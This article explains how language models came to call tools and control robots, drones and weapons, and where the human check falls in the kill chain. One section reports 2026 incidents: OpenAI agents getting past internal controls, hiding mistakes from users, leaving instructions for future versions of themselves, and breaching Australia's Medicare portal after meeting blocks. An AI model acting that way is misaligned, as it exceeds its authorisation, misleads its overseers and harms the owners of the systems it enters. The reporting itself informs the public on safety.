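# Language models in control of weapons: tool use, physical action and the missing human check

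## Language models, weapons and the human decision to strike

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to continue text. In chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a person types a question, the model produces an answer, and the person decides what to do with it. Companies and armed forces now also connect these models to software that acts on their output, so the text can send a payment, move a robot arm or direct a drone. Someone who reads a wrong answer on a screen can still catch the mistake. Weapons are the extreme case because when software carries out a model's text as an attack, a strike on the wrong target kills people and nobody can undo it.

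### From text to action

Part of the answer lies in how the text comes about. Developers first train the network to predict what comes next across an enormous body of writing, and then train it further to follow instructions. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

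$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the people running the model choose. The software usually draws one token at random in these proportions, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose a model that accepts both text and images is describing a drone image and has written "the vehicle is a". If only three continuations were possible, with scores of 2 for "truck", 1 for "bus" and 0 for "tractor", then at temperature 1 the model would write "truck" about 67 per cent of the time, "bus" 24 per cent and "tractor" 9 per cent. Halving the temperature raises "truck" to 87 per cent. People can also set the software to choose the top-scoring token every time. This removes the randomness, but the choice still depends on which word is likely to come next, given the picture and the model's training, rather than on a measurement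 of the vehicle. These probabilities may or may not closely match how likely the vehicle is to be a truck, a bus or a tractor.

An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It makes a plan, calls tools, reads the results and continues until its own output marks the task as done. A model that only answers questions is not yet an agent. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) adds to this definition a memory of earlier steps, which the agent uses to plan later ones. A tool call is structured text that other software executes as an action. Whether the call fetches a weather report or sends coordinates to an aircraft, the model writes a few similar lines that name a function and its inputs. The difference in what happens next depends entirely on the systems somebody has connected to the model.

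### A truck on a road

Military planners call the steps of an attack the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps for targets that turn up outside the day's plan: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a surveillance drone flying over a country road at dusk films a truck that may be carrying ammunition.

Finding the truck means only detecting it. Recognition software can do this by drawing a box around the vehicle on an operator's screen. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that such software is already routine in Ukraine. Fixing the truck means establishing what it is, and where, precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. Staff may send a second drone for a closer look or compare the video with an intercepted radio call, and software can overlay these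 sources on a single map. In this example, an analyst still judges that the load is ammunition and not flour.

The next step is tracking, and software can do most of it while the truck stays in view. If the truck drives under trees and two trucks come out on the far side, the people tracking it no longer know which one they were following. *Winning the Kill Chain Competition* (Penney, 2023) explains that the chain has then broken and they must go back to an earlier step.

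Most of the deliberation happens in the "target" step, which can be the longest of the six. Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, check the truck against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and obtain approval to attack. Software can help here too by proposing which available aircraft suits the job, and Penney argues for automating that matching. In the example, a commander reads the proposal and says yes or no. This is the human check, when a person can examine a proposed strike and refuse it.

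In the "engage" step, staff confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to whoever operates the weapon. Software may take over again for the last seconds of flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts that when Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their own course after losing the radio link. After the strike on the truck, sensors return to the road so that analysts can assess the damage and recommend a second strike if the first failed.

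Even when people do everything, they don't always deliberate for long before firing. The U.S. Air Force notes that when the aircraft that spots a target can also hit it, the last steps before firing may go ahead without a lengthy approval process. CSIS counts three to six people for one small strike drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Armies that use hundreds of thousands of drones therefore have a reason to hand some of those jobs to software.

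### In, on and out of the loop

The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the three usual terms for the human role. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, it selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and engages targets with no further human action.

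With a human in the loop, the truck on the country road is marked on the screen, and the drone doesn't attack until the commander approves. With a human on the loop, the screen shows that the drone will attack in twenty seconds, and it does so unless a supervisor stops it. If the person watching is distracted or the link fails at the wrong moment, the truck survives in the first case but may well be destroyed in the second. With the human out of the loop, the commander sends the drone to the road with a description of what to hit and learns the result later.

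The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. This covers weapons that a human supervises and can stop, as well as those with no human supervision. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and track targets, and even time the shot, as long as a person chooses what it attacks. That choice must be fairly specific, so a person may choose a particular formation of tanks but not just a model of tank. The wording of an order can therefore change how a weapon is classified. The same drone is semi-autonomous if told to "destroy that truck" and autonomous if told to "destroy any truck of that model".

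The Congressional Research Service points out that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. The hardware doesn't determine the category either. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, depending on its operator's preference. Just Security reports that the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, although its chief executive said in 2023 that a person still had to make the final decision on each target.

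Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where the loop is drawn. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of a radar-guided air-to-air missile. A pilot identifies an aircraft as hostile and fires, and the missile flies to the area, detects the aircraft with its own radar and steers itself in. A human is in the loop if it includes the decision to launch, but not if it covers only the missile's final approach. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* makes a related distinction between a "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon will follow, and a "firing loop". A person can control the rules without taking part in the decision to fire. For the truck, the relevant loop is the one around the individual strike, which includes a human only if a person looked at this vehicle and agreed to destroy it.

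A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the order to a person. The recognition program that finds the truck is decision support if its output goes to a commander's screen, and part of an autonomous weapon if its output goes straight to a munition. CSIS proposes broadening the definition of an autonomous weapon so that command software would itself count as one if it can pick targets and direct drones at them without an operator, even though it runs on a server and carries no explosive.

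### A gun without a language model, and a language model without a gun

Autonomous weapons are much older than language models. The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that protects warships against incoming missiles. It automatically detects, evaluates and tracks a threat, fires, and checks whether it has hit, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). It first went to sea in 1980 on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that designers automated guns of this class to respond faster than people can, because the missile may be seconds from impact.

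The Phalanx's computer applies a short set of tests to radar data, and nothing in it resembles reasoning in words. It checks whether an object is coming closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within limits that the crew can adjust. Depending on the mode the crew has chosen, the gun then either fires or recommends firing. The tests do not identify the object, and this has led to an accident. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of radar-reflecting decoy strips against an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, in its automatic mode, locked on to the cloud and fired a burst. Four rounds struck the Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

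A language model can also have a good deal of influence on who gets hit without being connected to a weapon. Davidovic gives several examples with trucks. In one, radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera tracker measures it at 38. A language model in the data pipeline treats the two readings as the same vehicle seen from different angles and with different delays, and reports one contact. In another, a commander says in plain language that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which. The agent searches all the sensor data, finds that three cameras caught a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and returns a probable answer with reasons.

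Neither agent fires anything, and a commander may still approve or refuse every strike. But if the two speeds belonged to two trucks, the commander sees only one vehicle on the map and has no reason to ask about the other. Davidovic compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out the video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the officer's selection of evidence explains why an innocent person stood trial.

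The truck cases are hypothetical. They are loosely based on Anduril's Lattice, a battle-management product, but Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice has an LLM agent at its core. Language models are already used in military work, however. Anthropic supplies its AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV.

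### Three claims

This section examines three claims about language models and weapons. One is that sophistication stops mattering once a system controls consequential actions. Sophistication is a model's ability to reason, perceive and plan. A consequential action is one that causes serious harm if wrong and is hard or impossible to reverse. The Phalanx seems to support the claim, because a few tests of speed and direction were enough for it to fire rounds into a battleship. One objection is that a system with better perception might have told the decoy from a missile.

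A separate claim is that autonomous strikes lack a human check they need. It has two parts, that the check is absent and that it is needed, and either part can be true without the other. Whether the check is absent depends on the person's position in the loop and on who assembled the evidence. The need for one depends on how often a person's approval stops a mistake, and on whether approval has some value even when it stops nothing, such as making a particular person answerable. The US military's position is changing. NDTV reports that the military's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, though a Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

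The remaining claim is that connecting models to tools leads towards both situations, as models control increasingly consequential actions with fewer people checking them. An agent that starts by summarising patrol reports needs one more tool to redirect a camera drone, and another to task an armed one. Neither addition requires a new model, and each may look like a small convenience to the officer who approves it. The US Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026, which Davidovic quotes, calls for developing agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

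## How language models learned to call tools

A tool call has no effect until other software carries it out, as OpenAI noted in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). Writing that software is ordinary work, but it was harder to get a model to write a request the software could read, and to do so when the answer would help. Three papers from 2022 and 2023 show how researchers did this with harmless tools.

### Toolformer

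Early language models often got simple arithmetic wrong and had no way to look up today's date. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to call tools such as a calculator and a calendar in the middle of a sentence. In one example, the model writes "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or", then requests in square brackets that a calculator divide 400 by 1400. It gets the answer, 0.29, and continues the sentence with "29%) passed the test".

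Paying people to mark up thousands of such sentences would have been expensive, and calls that look useful to a person may not help a model. The researchers therefore had the model write its own training examples. They gave GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a few handwritten examples of a tool in use, followed by a passage of ordinary web text. For each position in the passage, GPT-J computed the probability that a call would start there. The researchers usually kept up to five positions where that probability was above 5 per cent, and had the model write up to five candidate calls at each. Software then executed every candidate and recorded the result.

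Most of these calls were useless, so the researchers needed a filter. They kept a call only if its result made the rest of the passage easier to predict. The measure is the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next:

$$L_i(\mathbf{z}) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i}\,\log p_M(x_j \mid \mathbf{z}, x_{1:j-1})$$

Here $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, $i$ is the position of the call, $p_M$ is the model's probability, and $\mathbf{z}$ is any extra text the researchers put in front of the passage. The weights $w$ are largest for the tokens closest to the call. The first token after it gets a third of the total weight, and the weights fall to zero by the sixth.

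The researchers computed this loss three times. $L_i^+$ is the loss when $\mathbf{z}$ contains both the call and its result. $L_i^-$ is the smaller of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. They kept the call if

$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \geq \tau_f$$

where $\tau_f$ is a threshold. They set it at 1.0 for most tools, and at 0.5 for the calculator and the translator because these produced few usable examples.

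In one passage from the web, the writer divides two temperatures for Venus, 735 and 499 kelvin, and says that one is 1.47 times hotter than the other. GPT-J generated a calculator call just before that number, and the calculator returned 1.47. Suppose that "1.47" is a single token, that the model gives it a probability of 1 per cent without the result and 90 per cent with it, and that nothing changes for the later words. With natural logarithms, the drop in loss is then

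$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.01) \approx \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4.5 = 1.5$$

which is well above 0.5, so the call stays. These probabilities are invented to keep the sum short, but the real score for this call was 1.59. In another passage, 85 hospital patients make up 23 per cent of a group, and the model proposed dividing 85 by 23. The answer, 3.70, means nothing and the next number in the text is 65, so the call scored −0.02 and the filter removed it.

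The score measures how much a tool call helps the model predict the text that follows, which isn't quite the same as usefulness. A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92, even though it returned a song's chart history that had nothing to do with the passage. A sensible calendar lookup before a mention of an Easter egg hunt scored only 0.33.

Finally, the researchers put the surviving calls back into the passages and trained GPT-J on the result. The trained model, Toolformer, ends each call with a marker to show that an answer should follow. Software then pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the answer and lets the model continue. On one set of maths problems, Toolformer got 40 per cent right, compared with 7.5 per cent for the original GPT-J and 14 per cent for GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. But when Schick and colleagues repeated the training on smaller models,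 those below about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing from most tools.

How often the model used its tools depended heavily on how likely a call had to be before the model could begin one. When a call had to be the single most likely continuation, the model made one for 40 per cent of the questions in a test of factual knowledge. When the researchers relaxed the rule so that a call began whenever it was among the ten most likely continuations, the share rose to 98 per cent and accuracy rose from 48 to 54 per cent. But the model had tended to call tools on the questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and it stopped being selective in this way under the looser rule.

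Toolformer had five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a question-answering system and a translator into English. All five return information and change nothing else. The training method depends on this, because the software executes every proposed call before filtering out those that don't improve the model's predictions. An unnecessary calculation does no harm, but with an email tool, the researchers would have had to send thousands of unnecessary emails to find the useful ones. The filter's formula doesn't include a call's effects on the world, and Schick and colleagues acknowledged that the model doesn't even take into account how much computation a call requires.

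### ReAct and HuggingGPT

Toolformer could not use one tool's output as another's input, because GPT-J had generated each call in its training data separately. It also could not try a second search when the first returned nothing useful. *ReAct*, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had published a few months earlier, allows both. Most of its experiments left the model's parameters unchanged and put one to six worked examples in the prompt. The model then alternates between a "thought", which is a sentence of reasoning, and an action. After each action, software adds an observation to the text, such as a search result, and the model continues from there.

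At step $t$ the model's input is the whole record so far,

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. Yao and colleagues' change was to count free text as a kind of action. A thought has no effect on the outside world, but it becomes part of the input for the next step.

They tested this in ALFWorld, a simulated household that exists only as text. A model told to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp might write that lamps are usually on desks, go to the first desk, read a list of what is there and move on to the next. With the best of six prompts, the model completed 71 per cent of the games. Its best result without writing out thoughts was 45 per cent. A system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task completed 37 per cent. In a simulated online shop, the model succeeded 40 per cent of the time,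 compared with 30 per cent without thoughts and about 60 per cent for expert humans. The model could also get stuck repeating the same thought and action.

Yao and colleagues argued that people could read the model's thoughts to see why it acted as it did, and even edit them to correct its course. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the basis for this claim. It reports that ReAct's good results in ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, and that neither alternating thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explained them. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms was enough to hurt performance. If that is right, a supervisor who reads the thoughts learns less about why the model acted than Yao and colleagues suggested. The criticism concerns the prompts, though,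 and LLM agents still run on the same loop.

The ReAct paper also gave an early warning, in its ethics statement, that a model connected to the web or to physical surroundings could take harmful actions. The researchers limited the risk by giving the model no dangerous actions to choose from, so it couldn't edit Wikipedia or make real purchases.

In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) used a language model to direct other AI models. Hugging Face is an online library where developers share models for narrow tasks, such as finding objects in photographs or turning text into speech. ChatGPT receives a request and divides the work among these models in four stages.

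Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a boy and asks for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose, along with a spoken description of the new picture. In HuggingGPT's first stage, task planning, ChatGPT turns the request into a structured list that gives each task a name, a number, its inputs and the numbers of any tasks that must finish first. For example, pose detection must finish before image generation can start. HuggingGPT produced six tasks for a request of this kind.

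In model selection, software finds the models in the library that do each type of task, ranks them by number of downloads and puts the descriptions of the top few into a prompt. ChatGPT chooses one and gives a reason. In the third stage, task execution, the chosen models run and software passes each output to any task that needs it. Independent tasks run at the same time. In response generation, ChatGPT receives the results and writes an answer for the user.

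Human evaluators tried the system on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, they judged 78 per cent of the plans and 84 per cent of the model choices to be rational, and 63 per cent of the requests succeeded. That is close to the 66 per cent expected if mistakes at the two stages were independent (0.78 × 0.84). With the weaker Vicuna-13b as the controller, only 16 per cent succeeded, so the quality of the controller made a large difference even though specialist models carried out most of the tasks. Shen and colleagues warned that they couldn't guarantee a feasible plan, and that the controller sometimes broke the required format and caused errors in the program.

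The two designs differ most in how developers add a tool. Toolformer learns to use its tools during training, so a sixth tool would need new examples, another round of filtering and more training. In HuggingGPT, a developer adds a specialist model by supplying a description of it, without changing the language model. Later systems adopted this approach, including the [orchestrators](#) that turn a commander's order into tasks for several machines.

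### From plugins to a common protocol

OpenAI brought tools to ordinary ChatGPT users in March 2023 with plugins, which connected the chatbot to services such as the travel company Expedia and the grocery service Instacart. Each plugin came with a short file that described it once for people and once for the model. OpenAI's sample file for a to-do list used "Manages your TODOs!" for people and "An app for managing a user's TODOs" for the model. When a user switched on a plugin, software added the plugin's documentation to the conversation so that the model could write suitable requests.

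OpenAI limited what its own plugins could do. Its web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its tool for running code had no internet access. The company also acknowledged that plugins could make safety harder by letting a mistaken or misaligned model take harmful actions in new areas.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gave the same ability to any developer. The developer gives the model a function's name and required inputs. If a user then types "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday", the model can return a structured request for a function called send_email, with an address and a message filled in. The developer's code determines what happens to the request. On the day of the release, the developer Willison wrote in a blog note, *OpenAI*, that this was effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern, because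 the code sends the result back to the model, which then continues.

Function calling also combined the other two approaches. OpenAI had trained the models to recognise when a call was needed and to write it in the right format, much as Toolformer was trained. But the tools were described in the prompt, as in HuggingGPT, so a trained model could use functions that didn't exist when its training ended. OpenAI advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. It also warned that text returned by an untrusted tool could contain instructions that led the model to take actions nobody intended.

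Developers still had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an application with a tool, so ten applications and fifty tools could need 500 connectors. In late 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered a shared standard that requires only one connector per application and one per tool, or 60 in this example. An application requests a server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model can then select a tool and fill in the inputs without a person naming the tool. The list can change while the system is running, so a model can gain a new tool partway through its work.

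The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), recommended that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, and the current specification keeps the same wording. In technical standards, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice. Servers must check their inputs and control access, but applications are only advised to show a confirmation prompt. A developer can therefore follow the standard and still let every call go through without a human check.

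By July 2026 developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Many downloads are automatic repeats, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of working agents, but it suggests that connecting models this way has become widespread.

### A calendar or a motor

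In all these systems since HuggingGPT, the model works from a description of the tool and has no direct contact with it. Suppose a developer supplies a function called "move" that takes two numbers, and describes it as moving an object to a position. The model writes a call with the values 120 and 45, and software returns the word "done". The same call could have moved a window on a screen, a microscope stage or a heavy robot arm.

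A good description would mention the robot arm, and a model that reads it may make more careful calls. Developers can also build limits into the software that receives a call, so that the arm won't move while someone is standing next to it. But both safeguards depend on whoever connected the model to the arm. If the description is wrong or incomplete, the model can correct its mistake only from later results, and by then the arm may have moved. The Model Context Protocol requires applications to distrust extra notes about a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server.

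In August 2026 Anthropic began a limited trial of a similar standard for physical devices, the Model Hardware Standard, which lets AI agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and machines that handle liquids. It developed the standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia. According to Strands Agents, a developers' project that supports the standard, each device has two basic commands, read and write. Both a thermometer and a robotic arm can work this way, although a mistaken write to the arm can break something. An Anthropic manager told Fortune (2026) that the aim is to help scientists connect any model to their equipment. The standard is for laboratories and factories. [Robots and drones](#) raise further problems because they have to perceive and react to their surroundings.

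### Agents and other people's computers in 2026

By then, software agents had done damage using tools that controlled no machinery. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had got past its internal controls during training and taken part in what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident" involving Hugging Face, the company whose library HuggingGPT had drawn on. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* summarises six reports of further cases, which OpenAI released in September under a new disclosure framework. Some models had hidden mistakes from users, and others had left instructions for future versions of themselves or uploaded files to the internet so they could cite them.

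OpenAI cautioned that these were individual cases from an incomplete list and didn't show how often its models misbehave. The company chose which cases to publish and didn't give the total number of agent runs, so nobody outside it can calculate a rate. The reports show that such behaviour happens in systems built by a leading developer, but not that it is common.

The Australian case is clearer because a government has described it too. On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicine. It gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent met blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". ITPro's *Australian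 prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed unpublished statistics and the names of internal files. It also wrote files to an internal server. The portal held no individual medical records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any elsewhere.

The agent in the Medicare case was assigned to look something up, as Toolformer did with its Wikipedia search. Toolformer's search could only return snippets of text, whatever the model wrote, but the agent had tools that could change files on another organisation's computer, and the harmless wording of its task did not prevent that. OpenAI explained that its models "took actions we did not intend".

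According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past activity. A person would have had to be watching in June to refuse the action before it happened. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Albanese said investigators would look into why.

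More cases came out in October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that these involved financial, medical and government data, and that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents accessed outside systems.

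## Language models that move robots and drones

A language model exchanges text with a web service, but a robot arm needs motor commands many times a second, and the right command depends on where the arm and nearby objects are at that moment. Engineers have had language models choose from a list of movements the robot can already make, write a program that moves the robot, or output the movements directly.

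### Choosing a skill

If someone asks for help with a spilled drink, a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if there isn't one in the room. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system that controlled a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen at Google. SayCan avoided such suggestions by having the model choose from a fixed list of short skills the robot had already learned, each with a label such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge".

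SayCan gives every skill two scores. The language model supplies the first, which is the probability it assigns to the skill's label as the next step after the person's instruction. A separate network supplies the second from the robot's camera image. The researchers trained it with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its output estimates how likely the robot is to complete the skill from where it is now. SayCan multiplies the two scores and runs the skill with the highest product:

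$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

Here $i$ is the instruction, $\ell_\pi$ is the label of skill $\pi$, $s$ is the current state and $c_\pi$ means that the robot completes the skill. The first factor measures usefulness and the second feasibility. With invented scores for the spilled drink, and no sponge in view yet, the sum might look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
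|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Find an apple | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Using the language model's score alone, the robot would have tried to pick up a sponge it couldn't see, but with both scores it goes to look for one. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores every skill again. With the sponge now in view, picking it up is feasible and scores highest. This repeats until the highest-scoring step is "done".

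Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions in the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills. Human raters judged 84 per cent of the plans correct, and the robot carried out 74 per cent of the instructions. Without the feasibility scores, only 67 per cent of the plans were correct. The language model caused about two thirds of the errors. It often stopped too early, after the robot had fetched one of two objects, and it had trouble with requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple".

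### Programs and movements

A fixed list limits the robot to what somebody has already taught it. A language model can instead write a program that reads the robot's sensors and moves its joints. The program runs at ordinary computer speed, however long the model took to write it. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models write such programs for a simulated four-legged robot. Three Claude models kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stability. But when the robot started in random positions, sometimes on its back, one of the three, Claude Opus 4.6, never got it to stand. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

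A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. Google announced the first, RT-2, in July 2023. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Google took a language model that could already process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The model then output a string of numbers giving the position and rotation of the robot's gripper.

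This training preserved much of what the model had learned from the internet. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although Swift had never appeared in the robot data. But a list of numbers for a gripper is much harder for a supervisor to read than "find a sponge", so the supervisor has less information for judging the action before the arm moves.

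### A slow planner and a fast controller

A walking robot falls over if its corrections come too late. Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling the joints of their legged robots in real time would take about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested could produce one every two and a half to five seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers paused the simulator while each model computed its next command, because otherwise most of the direct-control tests would have measured only the delay.

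Size is one reason large models are slow. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Later vision-language-action models are smaller. One of them, π0, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to output a full second of movement. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra, the general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, is estimated to have trillions of parameters.

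Many humanoids use two models. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes how a larger reasoning model writes a plan and a vision-language-action model turns each instruction into low-level commands. A small controller can also run on the robot to keep it stable if the internet connection fails.

Another reason for the split, until recently, was that general models were bad at steering. In Anthropic's tests in July 2026, the best of them completed 5.5 per cent of simulated kitchen tasks when it controlled the arm directly. MolmoAct, a specialised model, scores 86 per cent on the same benchmark. GPT-6 Astra has largely removed this reason. Understanding Robots reports that the success rate for placing a block in a bowl rose from 5 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 95 per cent with Astra. In an Nvidia simulation, Astra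 succeeded in 74.8 per cent of attempts with no extra training on robot data, compared with 51 per cent for the best specialised model on the benchmark's leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026).

Speed remains a problem. When Astra controlled the simulated robot directly in Nvidia's test, it took an average of 18.6 seconds to compute each step. A drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover 186 metres in that time. If it hovered while it waited, a car it was following would keep moving. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay hosted by MIT, adds that internet connections contribute to the delay and that this kind of remote control may be less reliable than established robotic systems.

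Some of the lost time comes from the software connecting the model to the robot. Robocurve, a robotics evaluator, had Astra stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. It then changed the software so that the same model could send several commands without waiting for a new response before each one. Successes rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Berman and colleagues similarly concluded that a model's score depends as much on the robot body and the control method as on the model.

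A general model that supervises a specialised one can also make it perform worse. When Berman and colleagues let language models accept, change or replace MolmoAct's movements, every combination did worse on familiar tasks than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall in the study, reduced performance more than some weaker models did because it overrode good movements too often. It was more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, and solved a significant share of them.

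### Drones that take orders in words

*Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for civilian drones. An operator selects drones on a map and says what they should do. A language model translates the request into a small set of commands, such as fly to a point, hover or land, and software validates them. The language model never sends motor commands to the drones. If the operator says "follow the red sedan", a vision model finds the car in the video and tracks it. Another layer works out separate positions so that drones sent to the same place don't collide.

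Krishnan and Ting keep the layers separate so that an operator can trace a mistake. If a single large model sends the drone after the wrong car, it is hard to tell whether the model misread the instruction or lost track of the right car. Other researchers have given the language model more to do, as in TypeFly, which turns a person's words into a script for a single commercial drone. Krishnan and Ting's design is still a proposal, with no test results. Robots on the ground provide better evidence of how reliably language models control machines.

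### Sixty-one out of a hundred

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published a test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, then faced new room layouts and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 scored attempts.

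The tasks varied widely in difficulty. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving any packages, and Astra also got full marks on the toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. If full marks means ten successes in ten attempts, these four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of its other 60 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models placed a total of five dishes. Grasping was a persistent problem, and the robot got boxes onto a shelf only by squeezing them between its palms.

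The best success rate from a real workplace is much higher, at 96 per cent. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced on 10 November, controlled a humanoid on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins and laid them in trays in the order each car needed. Its manufacturer, Apptronik, said the models had improved greatly over a few weeks of extra training before they went to the factory. Most factory robots can do less, since the large majority, according to the research group Epoch AI, follow a script or a remote operator.

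Someone who wanted to use the same robot in a hospital corridor couldn't assume that it would succeed 96 per cent of the time there. A success rate is an average over the situations in which somebody measured it. If a share $w$ of situations are ordinary and the rest unusual, the overall rate is

$$P = w\,p_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{unusual}}$$

As an invented example, suppose a robot succeeds in 99 per cent of ordinary situations and 40 per cent of unusual ones. On a production line where 95 per cent of situations are ordinary, it would succeed 96 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40). In a place where half the situations are unusual, it would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. In an open setting, nobody knows either the share of unusual situations or the robot's success rate in them.

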